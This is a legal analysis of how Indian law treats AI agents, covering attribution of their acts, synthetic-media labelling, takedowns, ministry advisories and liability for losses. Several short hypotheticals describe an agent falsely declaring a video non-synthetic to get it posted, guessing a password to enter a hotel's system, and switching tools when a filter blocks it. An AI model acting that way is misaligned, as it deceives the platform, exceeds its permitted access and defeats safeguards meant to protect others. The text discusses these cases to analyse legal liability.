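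Attribution is harder when the customer is the one using an agent. Suppose a traveller subscribes to a personal assistant, which logs in to the seller's website and cancels the wrong flight. The traveller could argue that the company selling the assistant programmed it for thousands of subscribers at once, and so not "on behalf of" any one of them. The seller would answer that the traveller gave the assistant a password and sent it to the website. The seller probably has the better argument, because it received a valid login and had no reason to doubt it. If so, the law would treat the mistaken cancellation as the traveller's own message.

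The seller could try to protect itself under section 12. If a sender specifies that a message will bind only once the recipient acknowledges it, the law treats an unacknowledged message as never sent. However, an automated acknowledgement counts, so the airline's computer could confirm a mistaken cancellation within a second. The condition would help only if the acknowledgement had to come from a person or after a delay.

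Under Section 10A, a contract is not unenforceable "solely" because the parties made, accepted or revoked an offer electronically. So when the agent booked the stranded traveller's hotel room, the seller and the hotel could have made a binding contract even if no one at either company read the messages.

The word "solely" in section 10A leaves every other objection open. If the agent had confirmed forty rooms when the seller needed four, section 10A would stop the seller from objecting that the booking was electronic, and section 11 would attribute the acceptance to the seller. The seller could still argue that it never agreed to forty rooms, but this would be difficult because under the Indian Contract Act 1872 one party's mistake about a fact does not by itself make a contract voidable. The hotel would be in a weaker position if it knew the order was a mistake than if it had turned other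 guests away.

An AI agent is also not an "agent" under the Contract Act. Section 182 defines an agent as a *person* employed to act for another or to represent another in dealings with third persons, and software is not a person in law. Section 184 allows even a child to act as an agent towards third parties, although the child is not then answerable to the principal, the person the agent acts for. An AI agent is in a similar position, because it can commit its deployer but can't compensate it. A child is still a person, though, so a court would have to go beyond the section's wording to apply it to a program.

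The law of agency would otherwise be a natural place to look for answers. The law firm ANA Law Group, in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, expects that agentic AI will need to be tested against traditional principles of authority and attribution. Courts may well borrow from those principles, but the seller should be careful about asking them to, because the comparison could help or hurt its case.

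If a human clerk cancels a ticket without permission, the seller can argue that the clerk exceeded their authority, though this often fails because the seller is bound if its conduct led the airline to believe that the clerk had authority. Section 11 refers to authority in the part that covers people but not in the part that covers automatic systems, so it makes no difference to the airline that the seller instructed its agent never to cancel a ticket without checking the booking number. The seller can limit what its agent commits it to by restricting the cancellation tool or by agreeing with the airline in advance which requests to reject.

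## What the synthetic media rules require of agents

The February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules covers very little of what the travel seller's agent did. Its rules on synthetic media apply only to realistic sound and pictures, and the rebookings, the email to the hotel and the mistaken cancellation were text and transactions. The exception is the voicemail. A spoken label at the start would have let the traveller know she was listening to a machine, but the amendment probably doesn't require the seller to add one.

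### What counts as synthetic

The notification in The Gazette of India (2026) limits the new duties to audio, visual or audio-visual information. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, gives the rest of the definition. The material must be "artificially or algorithmically" created or altered with a computer so that it appears real, authentic or true. It must also depict an individual or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event. A realistic video of a flood that never happened meets this test, unlike an obvious cartoon of one.

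The rules exempt routine editing such as colour correction, noise reduction, transcription and formatting, according to *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, a critique by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. The day after notifying the amendment, MeitY published FAQs confirming that educational material and edits for clarity need no label if they misrepresent nothing, as Outlook Money's *AI-Assisted Content For Educational Purpose, Clarity Exempt From Synthetic Labelling* reported. So an agent can remove the hiss from a customer's recorded complaint without labelling the result, but filling an inaudible gap with new words in the customer's voice goes beyond routine editing.

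The definition does not cover text on its own, code, database entries or payments. Mondaq's *India's New Frontier in Digital Content and AI Regulation* points out that intermediaries still have general duties about unlawful information in any format. If an agent wrongly tells a passenger that their flight has left, the message might need a label if it is delivered in a lifelike voice but not if it is sent by email, even though the email can do as much harm.

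The October 2025 draft would have covered much more of agents' work because it was not limited to sound and pictures. An agent's emails could have counted as synthetic information if they appeared authentic. MeitY narrowed the definition after the consultation, which made the rules more workable for platforms and much less relevant to agents.

The synthetic media rules may not cover every forged document. WITNESS lists false documents among the harms that services must try to prevent. But a voucher for a hotel room that doesn't exist is hard to describe as a depiction of an individual or event, so it may not count as synthetic information. An agent is more likely to invent a voucher than a video, and if the rules don't cover the voucher, the customer would have to rely on ordinary consumer and criminal law.

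### Filters, labels and metadata

Rule 3(3) covers any intermediary whose service could "enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or sharing of synthetic media. The intermediary must use technical measures, such as automated filters, to stop users from making or sharing synthetic media that breaks any law.

The service must label synthetic media that is lawful. According to SCC Online, visual material needs a clear and noticeable label, and audio needs a spoken disclosure before it. The service must also embed permanent metadata (information stored with the file), including a unique identifier, where technically feasible. It may not let users remove or hide the label or the metadata.

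The final rules require the label to be prominent but don't set a size. The October draft would have made it cover at least 10% of the picture or, for audio, run through the first 10% of the recording. WITNESS welcomed the removal of that figure. A company that designs its labels around 10% is therefore following the draft, not the final rules. Secondary sources disagree about the size, and King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026) still has "10%" on its cover, beside the start date and the three-hour removal deadline.

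The metadata would help an investigator trace a file to the service that made it. WITNESS notes that the identifier is meant to "identify the computer resource of the intermediary". The investigator would then need the service's records to find the customer, and the customer's records to find out what the agent had been asked to do and whether anyone approved it. WITNESS would prefer metadata that lists each tool and edit, as the open standard C2PA does. Even that would document only how the file was made. If the travel seller's agent got a booking wrong and left a voicemail about it, the metadata would not show the mistake.

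The filters come closer to controlling agents because they work before the material exists. A speech service can block requests to imitate a politician's voice, whether they come from a person or an agent. But a filter can't reliably determine whether a video is defamatory, because that may depend on whether an accusation is true. An agent with several media tools might also try another tool if one blocks its request.

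### Who has to label the voicemail?

The voicemail is computer-generated audio, and the traveller took the speaker for a member of staff. The definition probably covers a voice that listeners cannot tell from a human's, because it compares the result with "a natural person", not a particular one. The word "individual" leaves some doubt. This voice was not copied from anyone, so a speech company could argue that it portrays no individual, and Vikaspedia gives voice cloning as an example of synthetic information.

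Finding the company that must label it is harder. At least three were involved:

- **The travel seller.** It was leaving its own message in the course of its own business, so it was not an intermediary for that message and Rule 3(3) does not apply to it.
- **The company that supplied the speech generator.** It turned the seller's text into sound, which looks like a service provided on someone else's behalf. If it is an intermediary, it should have put a spoken disclosure at the start and embedded metadata where feasible.
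- **The telephone company.** It is an intermediary, and read literally the rule might cover it, because a telephone network can "facilitate" the spread of synthetic audio. A court would be unlikely to expect it to screen calls for artificial voices.

The speech company's position is uncertain because of the Calcutta High Court's provisional view that ChatGPT is an originator. If a company that generates new material is an originator, not an intermediary, a labelling rule written for intermediaries does not cover many of the companies best placed to apply a label. The speech company could argue that it only read out words the seller's agent had written. That argument would help it keep its safe harbour but also bring it under Rule 3(3). A supplier that sells only to businesses might prefer avoiding the labelling duty to keeping safe harbour.

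MeitY could not easily have fixed this by naming deployers in the rule. The ministry made the amendment under section 87 of the IT Act, and Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* lists the clauses the ministry relied on. Those clauses let the government make rules about blocking content and about the guidelines that intermediaries must observe. Neither kind of rule would cover a travel seller speaking for itself, so a duty on every business that uses a synthetic voice would probably need an Act of Parliament or a different rule-making power.

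WITNESS asked MeitY to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and intermediaries, but the final rules did not. It argues that, in practice, the burden falls on the platforms that host material. The voicemail has no hosting platform to carry that burden.

The seller would still be sensible to have the agent begin each call with "This is an automated voice from your travel company". This takes about three seconds, and a traveller who knows she has heard a machine may be more inclined to check the booking. The spoken label is also more dependable than metadata, because an ordinary telephone call carries the sound but not the file's metadata. The seller can write the sentence into the calling software so that the label doesn't depend on the model's output.

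### When an agent posts on a large platform

Rule 4(1A) adds duties for significant social media intermediaries, which are platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before publishing a user's content, the platform must ask the user to declare whether the content is synthetic. It must then use technical measures to check the answer. If either the declaration or the check confirms that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it prominently.

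Suppose the seller's agent makes a realistic video of guests enjoying a hotel pool and posts it on Instagram. The seller, as the account holder, must make the declaration, but the agent fills in the form. The published guidance does not require a person to do it. If the agent answers "no" just to get the video posted, the seller has made a false declaration without anyone at the company seeing the question. The seller could avoid this by programming its posting tool to answer "yes" for every video the agent generates.

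A wrong answer could have consequences for the seller, even though the rules are addressed to the platform. According to Vikaspedia, a platform may suspend or terminate the account of a user who breaks the rules on synthetic information. The law may also require the platform to identify that user to the authorities or to a complainant. Someone harmed by an agent's video could use this to find out who runs the agent. WITNESS objects that the same provision could expose journalists and activists, since the user gets no warning and no chance to contest the disclosure. It wants any disclosure to require a court order.

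The technical check is the weakest part. WITNESS reports that current detection tools give inconsistent results, with significant rates of both false positives and false negatives. Tattle (2025), an Indian group that builds tools against online abuse and misinformation, said in its comments on the draft that detectors struggled with low-quality manipulations and that audio models performed badly on genuine samples. It concluded that platforms could not meet the duties the draft gave them.

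Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of a million uploads are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 18,000 synthetic items and 49,000 genuine ones, so 73% of the flagged items are genuine. If the platform labels them all, people will learn to ignore the label. If it sends them to staff, they must review 67,000 items before publication.

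### Three hours to remove content

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content of any kind, synthetic or not. Vikaspedia lists the new ones.

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
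| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Users' complaints in general | 15 days | 7 days |

WITNESS accepts that speed matters for images of child abuse and intimate images shared without consent, because each view adds to the harm. It objects that the three-hour deadline applies equally to notices about alleged defamation.

In three hours, a person can read an order and look at a video, but can rarely get the poster's side or a lawyer's advice. The Bengaluru company that hosts customers' agents might receive a notice at one in the morning about a synthetic video that the property broker's agent made of a rival. If the company has thirty employees and no night shift, software will have to act by four. The cautious setting is to remove anything named in a notice, because wrongly deleting a lawful video annoys one customer, while the company could lose its exemption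 by leaving up an unlawful one.

Companies had ten days to prepare for these requirements. The law firm Freshfields listed the questions still open, including what "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" means and how a platform can remove sensitive images within two hours. The drafting also shows signs of haste, since the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had to correct the text sixteen days after notifying it.

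The government has defended the rules as protection against deepfakes, most recently in an official statement of 6 August reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). It has also addressed platforms' worry that they might seem to be selecting content when they filter it, and so lose safe harbour. Vikaspedia explains that removing material to comply with the rules, including with automated tools, does not breach the safe harbour conditions.

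That protects the platform but not users whose lawful posts are removed. WITNESS had asked for notice to users, a way to contest decisions, and public reports on error rates, and MeitY adopted none of these. Tattle questioned whether the new duties were needed, since the IT Act and the criminal code already covered harms such as AI-generated nudes. The government can fairly reply that a criminal case takes years and a victim needs the image removed immediately.

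### Automated blocking goes to court

The largest dispute over the amendment concerns Rule 4(4), which is not about labels. Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against unlawful content. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that they must now find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under a court or government order.

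Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, more than 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to a rise in government orders. According to official figures that Sinha cites, government agencies sent platforms roughly 298,000 web addresses between March and July, 82% of them from state authorities. All of these figures cover content in general and don't count labels, so they don't show how well the labelling rules are working.

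Human review of Meta's blocking would be more practical than it may seem from the total. If Meta imposed nearly all the restrictions after the rule took effect on 20 February, it averaged about 41,500 a day. At one minute each, a team with 29 reviewers on duty at all times could check them all. A minute is enough to confirm that two posts are the same, though not to judge whether the original was unlawful. Meta could afford that many reviewers, so the lack of human review is partly Meta's choice and partly that of MeitY, which required automated blocking without requiring anyone to check it.

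A court petition has since strengthened the case for checking. On 25 November Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down Rule 4(4). The blocked posts in his petition include birthday wishes and a wedding invitation, according to Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026). He says the only thing the posts have in common is the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, and alleges that Meta uses these as keywords.

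Meta says its system matches copies and is still being refined. A wedding invitation is unlikely to be a copy of anything the government had ordered removed. One innocent explanation would be that the software matches only the photograph in a post, so blocking one post takes down every other post with the same picture. Meta also restored a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago on the day it was blocked, which is at least as consistent with a faulty filter as with a deliberate policy. The court may find out more, since Jain wants the government and Meta to produce the orders or keywords behind the blocks.

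His legal argument is that Rule 4(4) goes beyond the powers in the IT Act and ignores the safeguards in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*. In that 2015 case, the Supreme Court upheld the government's separate power to block content under section 69A because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with reasoned written orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard. An automated match gives the speaker no reasoned order and no hearing. The government's best reply is probably that an order already exists for the original and an identical copy raises no new question. That reply works for a re-uploaded video, but it is weaker when a journalist includes the same clip in a report about why it was banned.

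Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January. The same court is hearing a challenge by the legal news site LiveLaw (2026), which lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. The court issued notice on 19 November, which calls on the other side to respond. In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is contesting the Sahyog portal and an amendment on content blocking (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, July 2026).

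Another case may give users some protection sooner. *In spotlight after HC ruling* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October a High Court held that natural justice requires notice to the people affected by a takedown, although the rules do not mention notice. Notice matters more when an agent manages the account. If the platform's message goes to an inbox that only the agent reads, the agent might post the blocked video again, and the seller could lose its account before anyone there knew of the first removal.

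The Delhi petitions attack automated blocking, so if they succeed the labelling and metadata duties would probably remain.

### The proposed continuous label

MeitY has since proposed a stricter label. Its spring 2026 draft of a second amendment initially covered advisories and the oversight of digital media, and MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set a 14 April deadline for comments. MeitY later added a continuous label to the draft, to be displayed for as long as the material plays. Viewers who join a video halfway through would then see the label, and a short clip cut from the video would keep it.

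This suits video better than speech. A disclosure spoken throughout a voicemail would drown out the message, so MeitY would have to accept something like a repeated phrase or a background tone, or keep the audio disclosure at the start.

The wider draft has also drawn objections. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and rights groups, warned in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* that measures without adequate legal safeguards and transparency could undermine trust in digital services. In August an official said MeitY might notify the part on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). In that case, the continuous label would have to wait. The label was still a proposal in early December, and for now a spoken disclosure at the start of a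 recording is enough.

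## Whether advisories on unreliable models bind anyone

In March 2024, MeitY issued two advisories, two weeks apart, that are the closest the Indian government has come to regulating unreliable AI models. The first told companies to get permission before offering such models, and the second replaced that requirement with a warning to users. Neither advisory binds a company that runs its own agent. Even if the second did, the warning would do little to make the agent safer.

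### Two letters in two weeks

MeitY had already written to intermediaries on 26 December 2023, telling them to follow the due diligence rules. In February 2024, an answer recorded in the Rajya Sabha (2024) described failure to comply as a breach of the IT Rules. The wording leaves it unclear whether the breach would be ignoring the letter or ignoring the rules it described, and lawyers had the same difficulty with later letters.

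The first AI advisory came shortly before a general election, after Google's Gemini chatbot answered a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). The advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), mentions neither Google nor Gemini. MeitY complained only that intermediaries were neglecting their duties, and told them to get "explicit permission" before making any "under-testing / unreliable" model, software or algorithm available to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days.

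Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reported that Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, replied on social media that it concerned only "significant and large platforms", not start-ups. MeitY had requested compliance "with immediate effect", but three days later, on 4 March, Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, said the advisory was not binding and was aimed at social media companies, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

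MeitY replaced the letter on 15 March. The comparison below draws on AZB & Partners, JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* and Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* for the second version.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label only |
| How to warn users | A "consent popup" is suggested | A popup or an equivalent |
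| Unlawful content | Users must not be able to post what the IT Rules or IT Act forbid | Extends to content that any other law forbids |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | The company's systems must not permit them | Unchanged |
| Synthetic text, sound or pictures usable as misinformation | A label or metadata that can identify the service, the user or the first creator | Also identifies whoever later changes the material |
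| Terms of service | Must explain the consequences of dealing in unlawful content | Unchanged |
| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately |

The second letter was less strict about permission but broader in other ways. Inc42 quotes the new labelling clause, which covers foundation models and "further development on such models". An agent built on someone else's model fits that phrase quite well. The clause on synthetic material also includes text, which MeitY left out of its binding February 2026 amendment. An agent's misleading email could therefore need a label under the advisory but not under the amendment.

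### Why a letter is not a rule

Section 79 requires an intermediary to observe due diligence and any other guidelines that the central government "may prescribe". In the IT Act, "prescribed" means prescribed by rules, and the government must lay its rules before Parliament. MeitY neither issued its letters as rules nor laid them before Parliament. It can write to companies on any subject, but it can't add a condition to the safe harbour by letter.

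Some official letters have legal force because a statute gives it to them. A platform that ignores a proper notice about a particular unlawful video can lose its exemption. CERT-In's 2022 directions on reporting cyber incidents rest on a section of the IT Act that lets the agency demand compliance. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that the March advisories cite no such specific provision. AZB & Partners concluded that the second advisory was not binding, partly for that reason and partly because it is worded only as a recommendation.

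Much of the advisory repeats duties that intermediaries already had. A platform whose users post impersonations made with its image generator may be breaching Rule 3 of the IT Rules even without the advisory. Tripathy therefore warns that ignoring a non-binding advisory can still amount to ignoring a binding rule. Only the label for unreliable models, the popup and the general ban on bias go beyond the rules. In 2024, it would have been hard to punish a company just for refusing to comply with those parts.

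The permission requirement had the weakest legal basis. Tripathy argues that it would have created a licensing system that the Act does not authorise. Applicants also had no practical way to apply, because the government had no testing standard, no recognised laboratories and no list of what to submit.

Companies may still comply. Saraf and Partners read the officials' comments as a sign that they expected companies to do so, whatever the letter's legal status. The ministry that sends advisories also oversees the takedown system and writes the next set of rules, so a large platform has good reasons to go along with a request as minor as adding a popup.

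### Who has to take notice

Both advisories are addressed to "intermediaries" and "platforms", but the IT Act defines only "intermediary". Inc42 says the second advisory went to eight large services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google, Microsoft and ShareChat. Sarvam AI and Krutrim, two Indian companies that build their own models, did not receive it. However, AZB & Partners notes that although MeitY's ministers said smaller companies were exempt, the ministry never wrote that exemption into the revised advisory. Tripathy advises every intermediary to take the advisory seriously.

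The travel seller could be a "platform" in the everyday sense, since it sells through a website. But MeitY presented the advisory as guidance on intermediaries' due diligence, and a company that acts for itself has no such duty. Tripathy thinks "platform" probably means other kinds of intermediary, such as search engines and online marketplaces, and that MeitY would be open to challenge if it tried to cover anyone else. The seller is an intermediary for the hotels' listings on its site, so MeitY could ask it to label an AI tool that hotels use to write those listings, but not the agent that the seller uses to rebook its own customers.

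The advisory may also fail to cover model developers. In 2024 Tripathy assumed that OpenAI was an intermediary when it offered ChatGPT and that the advisory applied to it directly. If other courts adopt the Calcutta High Court's provisional view that ChatGPT is an originator rather than an intermediary, the advisory would not apply to OpenAI when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

Contracts may impose the advisory's requirements where the law does not. Tripathy expects intermediaries to demand warranties, audits and indemnities from the developers whose models they use. The Bengaluru company that hosts other people's agents might likewise require each customer to display a warning. The customer would then have a contractual duty to the host to display it, but MeitY could not enforce that duty.

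### The draft rule that would give advisories force

MeitY proposed to change this on 30 March 2026. Rule 3(4) of its draft Second Amendment would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" the ministry's written clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. Compliance would become part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. Each document would have to

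- specify its statutory provision or legal basis
- specify whom it applies to and what they must do
- be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules.

It would also have to concern the implementation, interpretation or "operationalisation" of duties already in that part of the Rules. Digital Policy Alert's *India* recorded that the 21 April revision added the continuous label for synthetic media.

The March 2024 advisory would fail these tests because it cites no specific provision and leaves unclear what counts as a platform. MeitY would have to reissue it, and the new version could probably tie the label to the existing rule against misinformation. Prior permission would be much harder to justify, because the Rules contain no duty to ask the government before releasing software.

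MeitY called the draft "clarificatory and procedural" and said it would improve legal certainty. This claim has some merit. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that platforms had been able to contest or delay acting on advisories without consequence, which limits their use when the ministry needs to respond to a new kind of deepfake within a week. A requirement to name its legal basis might also have alerted the ministry in March 2024 that it didn't have one. JSA (2026) adds that if a direction went too far, a company could challenge it under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts review government action.

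Opponents say the change is anything but procedural. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of a sweeping power to issue binding instruments, as ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reported. The Global Network Initiative saw a risk of more censorship and weaker privacy. SFLC.in, a legal group that works on digital rights, made the most detailed case. It argued that:

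- Only law can restrict free speech, and the Supreme Court held in *Bijoe Emmanuel v State of Kerala* that departmental instructions are not law.
- Parliament would see Rule 3(4) itself but none of the advisories that MeitY later issued under it.
- MeitY would not have to consult anyone or give public notice, so users might never learn which instructions governed what they could post.
- Platforms facing the loss of safe harbour would remove lawful material to be careful.

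MeitY could answer the first argument by saying that the binding force would come from Rule 3(4), which is law. That doesn't answer the second argument, because Parliament let the government prescribe guidelines through rules, and MeitY would be using one rule to avoid making more. The lack of publication looks like the worst flaw, and it would also be the easiest to fix. A platform can challenge an unlawful direction in court but may prefer to comply if its protection from liability for millions of users' posts is at stake, and users can't challenge a direction they have never heard of.

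A company that hosts agents would have more official communications to handle. JSA recommends a formal process for receiving MeitY's communications, a legal review of each one and a record of how the company responded. A business that runs only its own agent would not need to do this, because Rule 3(4) applies to intermediaries.

The draft was still not final in early December, seven months after comments closed, and MeitY had not notified Rule 3(4) separately. The ministry has kept issuing advisories in the meantime. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new one that calls on platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, along with the action taken and the alleged violation. Critics of the takedown system have been asking for this sort of protection. Rule 3(4) would have required platforms to provide it, but for now they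 can ignore the advisory.

MeitY may also soon weaken its own threat to withdraw safe harbour. In November officials were considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). If that change left a company with little safe harbour, it would have less to lose by ignoring an advisory.

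### What a warning does for an agent

A label such as "AI output may be unreliable" makes some sense on a chatbot, because the user can check the answer before relying on it. The travel seller's agent might have displayed the label on the duty manager's screen. The customer whose ticket the agent cancelled would not have seen it, and couldn't have done anything about the cancellation if they had.

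The 2024 advisory does not require the company to test a model, keep a log or have a person approve anything. Chandrasekhar had recommended labels and explicit consent to companies as the "best way to protect yourself". Other Indian regulators have asked for more, but in documents that are also only advisory. AZB & Partners lists a March 2026 note from the competition authority encouraging firms to audit their own AI systems, and a May 2026 advisory from the securities regulator asking for documentation, impact analysis, review and testing of any system change.

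MeitY has never defined "unreliable" either. Tripathy points out that even the most widely used AI tools have error margins, so on a strict reading they all need the label. Users would then see the same warning on well-made and badly made products. On a looser reading, each company decides whether its own product is unreliable, and few will conclude that it is.

"Unreliable" is even harder to define for an agent, because an agent's reliability depends on the length of the job. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a fifty-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

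| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A developer could honestly advertise the model in the top row as 99% reliable, but a deployer who gave it fifty-step jobs would see two in five fail. To finish 99% of those jobs correctly, the model would need to get 99.98% of steps right, which allows about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

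The numbers change if errors cluster in the harder jobs. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half the jobs, which are easy, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 99% per step, but 68% of fifty-step jobs now succeed.

The success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that fails on one job in a thousand by cancelling a stranger's ticket may be worse than one that fails on four in ten but stops and tells someone each time. The difference depends largely on which tools the deployer connected and what it allowed the agent to do with them, and the model's developer can't put that information on a label.

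The travel seller could test this itself by running the agent on old bookings with the real cancellation tool disconnected. If the agent handled 300 representative bookings without choosing a wrong ticket, the seller could be about 95% confident that the true rate of that mistake was below 1%. At a thousand cancellations a month, that could still mean up to ten wrong ones.

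## Who pays for the loss an agent causes

The customer whose ticket the travel seller's agent cancelled still had to fly. Suppose the original ticket cost ₹6,000, the airline refunded ₹2,500 of it, and the last seat on the same flight cost ₹14,000. The mistake cost the customer ₹11,500. The seller will usually have to pay for this loss under Indian consumer or contract law, not the DPDP Act. Whether the seller can recover any of the money from the vendor or the model developer depends mostly on the contracts among those companies.

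### No compensation under the DPDP Act

The Data Protection Board will be able to penalise a company, but under section 34 of the Act, the money goes to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. No section expressly lets the Board award compensation. It can accept a voluntary undertaking from the company or direct the two sides to try mediation, and either could lead to a payment to the victim if the company agreed. The Board would have some leverage, because it could refuse an undertaking that left victims uncompensated and continue towards a penalty.

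Section 43A of the IT Act requires a company that is negligent in protecting sensitive personal data to pay damages to anyone who suffers a wrongful loss as a result. The DPDP Act deletes that section, but the deletion has not taken effect. Under the Gazette notification, which MYND Integrated Solutions reproduces, subsections (1) and (3) of section 44 started in November 2025, but subsection (2), which removes section 43A, starts eighteen months after publication. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates also places the deletion in the final stage of the Act's commencement, so section 43A should last until May 2027. A claim over an earlier leak should survive the section's removal, because under the General Clauses Act 1897 a repeal does not normally cancel rights that people already have.

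Even today, Section 43A might not help the traveller whose passport went to the hotel. The 2011 rules under it define sensitive data as passwords, bank and card details, health and medical information, sexual orientation and biometrics. Passport numbers and home addresses are not on the list. She would have a better claim if the agent had sent the hotel her card details, but she would still have to show a loss. Removing the section therefore takes little protection from her, but a good deal from someone whose medical records an agent leaks.

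Parliament left the neighbouring section 43 in place. It provides compensation when someone enters a computer system, or deletes or alters information in it, without permission from whoever is in charge. Suppose the agent, searching for rooms during the storm, had guessed a password and entered a hotel's reservation system. The hotel could claim compensation from the seller. Most of section 43 does not require an intention to cause harm, but the seller would reply that the section refers to a "person" and that no person broke in. A court would then have to decide whether the agent's entry was the seller's act.

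### Can a victim still sue over a data leak?

Section 39 of the DPDP Act bars civil courts from hearing "any matter for which the Board is empowered". The section has been in force since November 2025, but most of the Board's powers are not yet in force, so for now it keeps few matters out of the civil courts.

From May, a company could argue that every lawsuit over a data leak belongs before the Board. The victim could reply that claims for damages don't, because the Board has no power to award them. Section 38 supports the victim by making the Act an addition to other laws, but it also gives the Act priority where they conflict, and judges have already been referring litigants to the Board, as Chaudhary described. The company's reading would leave someone who lost money through a leak with no court to go to, so the victim's reading seems better, though a court might not accept it.

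The traveller could instead go to a consumer commission, a tribunal that hears complaints against sellers and service providers. In *Imperia Structures v Anil Patni* (2020), a flat buyer's case, the Supreme Court held that a similar bar in the real estate law did not prevent a consumer complaint, because the commissions are not civil courts. She could therefore complain that the seller handled her passport carelessly. Without evidence of fraud or some other expense, she would probably receive only a small award for distress.

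The cancelled ticket should not raise this problem. The agent altered a personal record, but the customer is complaining about losing a seat they paid for.

### Claims over the cancelled ticket

A contract claim does not require proof of carelessness. If the seller agreed to arrange a flight and then cancelled it without being asked, it broke the agreement, even if its choice of software was sensible. Section 73 of the Indian Contract Act covers loss that arises naturally from the breach or that both sides knew was likely. That includes the ₹11,500 loss, but probably not a ₹500,000 business deal that the customer missed by arriving late, unless they had told the seller about the deal when booking.

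A customer trying to recover ₹11,500 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but they can file a complaint with the consumer commission where they live without one, and they pay no fee on a claim this small. The Consumer Protection Act 2019 defines a deficiency as any fault or shortcoming in how a business performs a service, which covers a wrongly cancelled ticket. If the seller's terms disclaim "errors by automated systems", a state or national commission can declare that term void if it is unfair. This takes longer than an ordinary complaint to a district commission, so the clause might still deter some customers.

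The customer has much weaker claims against the vendor and the developer. Legal60 points to sections 84 and 85 of the same Act, on the liability of product manufacturers and service providers. But the Act defines a product in terms of goods and substances, and it is doubtful whether hosted software qualifies. The Act also excludes economic loss from the "harm" covered by product liability claims. A patient injured by an agent that controls an insulin pump might therefore succeed, but someone who had to buy another plane ticket because of an agent's mistake would not.

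The EU and Australia have widened their definitions of "product" and "defect" to include software and AI systems that change over time, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026). If India copied only the new definition of a product, the ticket customer's claim would still fail, because the exclusion of economic loss would remain.

Negligence has a similar limit. Indian judges often follow English cases on negligence, and English courts rarely award damages to a stranger for purely financial loss. The small hotel that held forty rooms until midnight for the seller's agent lost a night's income but suffered no physical damage. As a business, it would also struggle to qualify as a consumer. It may be the least likely of the victims in these examples to be compensated.

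If a negligence claim does reach a judge, the vendor's conduct will matter. The law firm Poovayya & Co, writing in Legal60, advises developers to test agents in realistic conditions and build in alerts to a human, and deployers to run a pilot first. No statute requires these steps, but a company that skipped all of them would struggle to show that it took care. Mondaq's *Commercial AI Deployments* adds that courts may ask whether a provider encouraged customers to rely on its product. Advertising an agent as able to "handle cancellations without supervision" therefore strengthens the claimant's case.

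Sometimes the deployer suffers the loss. In one of Legal60's examples, a company deploys an agent to move its advertising budget to the most effective campaigns. The agent cancels every campaign as ineffective, and the company loses users before anyone notices. Because the company bought the agent for commercial use, it probably cannot take its claim to the consumer commission. It would have to rely on its contract with the developer, who could argue that the agent did what it was meant to do. Even if the company won, it would have to estimate the value of customers it never gained.

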